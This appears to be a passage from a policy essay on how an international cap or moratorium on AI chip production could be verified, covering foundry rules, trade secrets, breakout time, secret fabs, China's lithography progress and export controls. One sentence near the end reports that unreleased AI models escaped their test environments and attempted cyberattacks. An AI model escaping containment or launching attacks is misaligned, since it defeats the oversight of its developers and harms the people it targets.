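In January 2025 the US government responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which fabs and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm, 14 nm or a more advanced node is a restricted AI chip for data centres. They can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised company designed the chip. Otherwise, the fab or an approved packaging company could originally overcome it by confirming that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. This gave packaging companies a role like the one they would have under a production cap. Enforcement was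 still in question in August 2026, when a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to apply the rule (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

The government's tighter version of the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced AI chips. The location of the designer's ultimate parent company can matter too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change sharply restricts the fast track through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from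 getting advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that fabs can also no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, and the new controls threaten supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. This disruption is the practical drawback of using the manufacturing process to identify AI chips. Inspectors under a treaty could avoid much of the disruption by examining the chips themselves, but they would also face governments with far more resources than a shell company.

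### Trade secrets

Chipmakers have good reason to fear that inspections would expose trade secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of its 2 nm process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on company screens. An inspector from a rival country could be an even greater risk. Inspections could also expose the designs of TSMC's customers, who compete with one another.

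Wasil and colleagues reply that inspectors could have enough access to check compliance but not enough to learn much else. Baker points to nuclear arms control, where inspectors verified agreements without seeing most of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker also found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they emit radiation. Baker leaves open whether inspectors could verify AI agreements while protecting trade secrets equally well.

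How many secrets an inspection exposes depends on what inspectors have to check. They can count wafers, rejected dies and HBM stacks without learning how a fab prints its circuits, but checking a chip's design exposes much more. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine designs and test randomly chosen chips under strict information security. Baker notes that inspecting chipmaking machines instead of finished chips might be much harder, disrupt production more and reveal more secrets. Chipmakers would therefore accept a cap based on simple counts more easily than a hardwired pause, because a pause would require inspectors to study each new design closely enough to confirm that it could not train frontier models.

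## Hidden factories and states outside an agreement

Inspectors can only count chips at fabs they know about and are allowed to enter. A government that wanted more chips could build a fab in secret, withdraw from the agreement and use its declared fabs as it liked, or refuse to join at all. In each case, the breakout time would determine how much warning other governments got. Breakout time is a concept from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond.

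For chips, breakout time is the wait for the first chip plus the time to make enough of them. The table gives rough values for 100,000 AI chips with two large dies each. It assumes a new wafer spends three months in the fab and ten weeks in packaging and testing. It also assumes a secret fab takes as long to build as TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which started production about three and a half years after construction began.

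| Starting point | Wait for the first chip | Time to make 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Working fab, 10,000 wafers a month | About 5 months | 2 weeks |
| Secret fab built with foreign machines, 1,000 wafers a month | About 4 years | 8 months |
| No fab and no foreign machines | A decade or more | Depends on the fab |

A state that withdraws already has working fabs, so others would have about half a year to react, or less if that state had stored finished dies. A state that never joined could fall in any row of the table, depending on what it already owns.

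Scher and colleagues give the "decade or more" figure for a world that has decommissioned both its AI chips and the supply chain for them. A moratorium that left fabs idle but intact would give much less warning, because the owners would only have to restart them. MIRI's draft would allow production to continue for its benefits, even though this would shorten the breakout time. The governing council could limit annual output so that no member could build up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

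The risk of a quick breakout is also why the draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. A country that bought the machines for the large fab in the table could make 100,000 chips every two weeks, whereas a sale of 100,000 chips would supply that number only once. Equipment sales would need consensus on the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block a sale to a country that it expected to divert the machines or withdraw from the agreement. Non-members would need permission to buy even ordinary chips made at 28 nm or finer.

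### Could a state hide an advanced fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could make frontier AI chips in a secret fab today, because the fab would be too large and complex to hide. A leading-edge fab costs more than ten billion dollars, uses as much electricity as a small city and relies on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Each EUV machine costs $200 million to $400 million. ASML, the only supplier, depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for the optics. ASML's engineers also install and maintain the machines, so ASML would probably notice if one went missing.

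But a secret fab could be much smaller than a commercial one. TSMC's largest sites can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month. The secret fab in the table processes 1,000, yet it would make 144,000 AI chips a year even if 60% of its dies failed. It would still need almost every type of machine that a large fab needs, and a supply of HBM. Other governments would therefore be more likely to discover it through its purchases than through the size of its building.

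Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to become less effective as dangerous AI requires fewer chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A secret fab could make those from roughly 100 wafers, which a research laboratory's production line could process.

Hidden data centres would probably become a problem sooner than hidden fabs, because a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital. Tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips would keep fab controls effective for longer.

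In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that inspectors would have more sites to watch if more countries made advanced chips. Someone might also invent a way to make AI chips without a massive fab, though Barnett calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. MIRI's draft aims to prevent such an invention by restricting research into better ways of making AI chips. Barnett also recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept future verification, but China has already acquired a great deal of it.

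### Advanced chips without EUV

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML has never delivered one to China. China still makes advanced chips using immersion lithography, an older technology that prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of liquid.

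A single DUV exposure cannot print the finest patterns, so SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, splits them across several exposures. This technique, called multipatterning, adds cost, and each extra exposure is another chance to misalign the layers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China uses imported ASML machines to make all its advanced chips, including the processor in Huawei's latest phones.

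heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* describes EUV as the only economical way to mass-produce complex chips from the 5 nm generation onwards. But a government that was breaking a treaty might accept costs that would bankrupt a company. Huawei hopes to go much further and make 1.4 nm chips. If it made them in large quantities, it would overturn the industry's view that 5 nm production needs EUV, as Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) points out. For now this is only an ambition.

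An agreement would therefore have to cover immersion machines as well as EUV machines, or it would miss all of China's AI chip production. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, and chipmakers also use them to make memory and many ordinary chips, so tight limits on them would affect far more of the economy than limits on EUV machines alone.

China's output of AI chips is still small. Huawei accounted for about 3% of the computing power that the five largest suppliers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. That share may overstate what China can make alone, because some of the processors may have contained dies that TSMC had unknowingly supplied.

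The main shortage is of production capacity, which Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Huawei has taken 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 and the AI chip designer Cambricon 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next Ascend processor by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

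High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume. Huawei still ships processors with its own brand of HBM and does not say who makes it. An unnamed supplier would be a serious problem under an agreement, because inspectors can compare HBM deliveries with finished chips only if they know every factory that makes HBM.

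### Would it take a decade to replace ASML?

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. Huawei was coordinating more than 3,000 researchers on the programme. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team had finished the prototype in early 2025, so a programme of that size kept its main result out of the news for most of a year. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but the delay is still a reason to doubt that outsiders would quickly discover a secret effort to build chipmaking machines.

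Progress since then has been modest. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it says has 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its export controls are futile.

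China is closer to replacing ASML's immersion machines. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Chipmakers will use the first ones for testing, and many critical parts still come from Japan. The Financial Times compared an earlier machine from the same programme to a model ASML introduced in 2008. But an agreement that monitored only ASML would miss these machines, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese toolmakers.

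The estimate of a decade or more looks reasonable for EUV. Even if China met the 2030 date, it would have needed about 12 years from the start of American pressure to make its first working chips, and mass production would take longer. ASML shipped research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2019.

SMIC made useful AI chips after China was cut off from the best equipment, using machines it had already bought. China's record therefore does not support the broader claim that a country in that position would need a decade. To get a decade of warning, governments would have to dismantle those machines as well as block new sales. Most countries would take longer than China, which has more money and engineers. But all these timelines come from a period when AI did little of the engineering, and a state with strong models might move faster.

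### What export controls have slowed

The United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own in 2023. ASML now needs a Dutch licence to export immersion machines as well as EUV ones. Meanwhile, China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% that year to 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026.

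Export controls have held back China's lithography equipment most. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* calls lithography the most stubborn bottleneck in China's equipment industry. Chinese suppliers provided only 18% of the lithography equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, but over 40% of the machines for etching and for depositing thin films. Their share of all fab equipment rose from about 10% to 35% in three years. The controls probably sped this up by making foreign suppliers unreliable, but the Chinese government also had its own targets for self-sufficiency and now requires new production capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment.

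American policy on foreign-owned fabs in China is the closest existing equivalent to a production cap. In August 2025 the US government announced that it would end the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or technical upgrades. The companies then received annual licences for 2026. The policy limits output by withholding machines, without anyone having to count chips. It works only if the owner depends on foreign equipment, and a fab can still raise its output by improving yields.

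The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion lithography machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules.

Servicing affects breakout time because a state that left an agreement would need spare parts to keep its fabs running. But a servicing ban would not stop those fabs immediately. Chinese companies have already prepared for one by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

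ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the proposed MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill as a threat to Dutch sovereignty and the economy. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considered such pressure unacceptable between partners.

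These controls are imperfect evidence of how a mutual halt would work, because they aim to slow one country while others keep building. China wants to replace the missing machines and has little reason to let inspectors in. Under a mutual halt, the Chinese government would have to stop SMIC itself, but it would have less reason to build a rival supply chain because it would know that TSMC had stopped too. A government that expected the agreement to collapse might still continue in secret. Suppliers would lose more under a halt than under the current controls. ASML can replace lost Chinese sales with orders from Taiwan and South Korea, but a worldwide moratorium would remove much of that demand too.

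Export controls also make a later halt easier by keeping the most advanced production concentrated, as Barnett recommends, but they make it harder by encouraging China to develop suppliers that Western governments cannot cut off.

### Who would agree to stop?

In September 2026 the heads of three leading American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development of frontier AI after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. American and Chinese chip policies remained competitive that autumn. The United States tightened its export rules in November, and Chinese companies continued to expand production.

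*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade limits to win a mutual slowdown. A production moratorium would face this objection because it would freeze each country's share of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute about 1.1 million of 20.2 million chips to China. Negotiators could offset the imbalance by letting China make more chips for a time or by having American companies retire some of theirs, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept either.

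The threat also depends on what the United States still has to withhold. China already does without EUV machines and buys a growing share of its other equipment at home, so the threat weakens each year. The threat would work better if American negotiators could promise to relax existing controls in return for a deal. But relaxing controls on equipment would shorten China's breakout time if it later withdrew from the deal.

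Taiwan would also have to take part, although neither China nor the United States recognises it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's fabs.

Without a deal, one government could try to act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused its own AI development, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The unilateral chip moratorium that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest as a last resort would mean stopping production in other countries too. The United States could try to do this by withholding design software, chipmaking machines and spare parts, but it would need Dutch and Japanese help. The Dutch reaction to the much narrower MATCH Act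 suggests that such help would be hard to get.

The remaining options are sabotage and military force. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says force might be necessary in extreme cases, but leaders might not be willing to commit to it. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably follow through. He also warns that a war between the United States and China would make negotiations infeasible and could push both sides to develop more advanced AI for military advantage. Destroying TSMC's fabs would remove most of the world's advanced chip production but leave SMIC's intact, so China would gain relative to everyone else. To stop SMIC too, a foreign government would have to attack factories in China, which has nuclear weapons.
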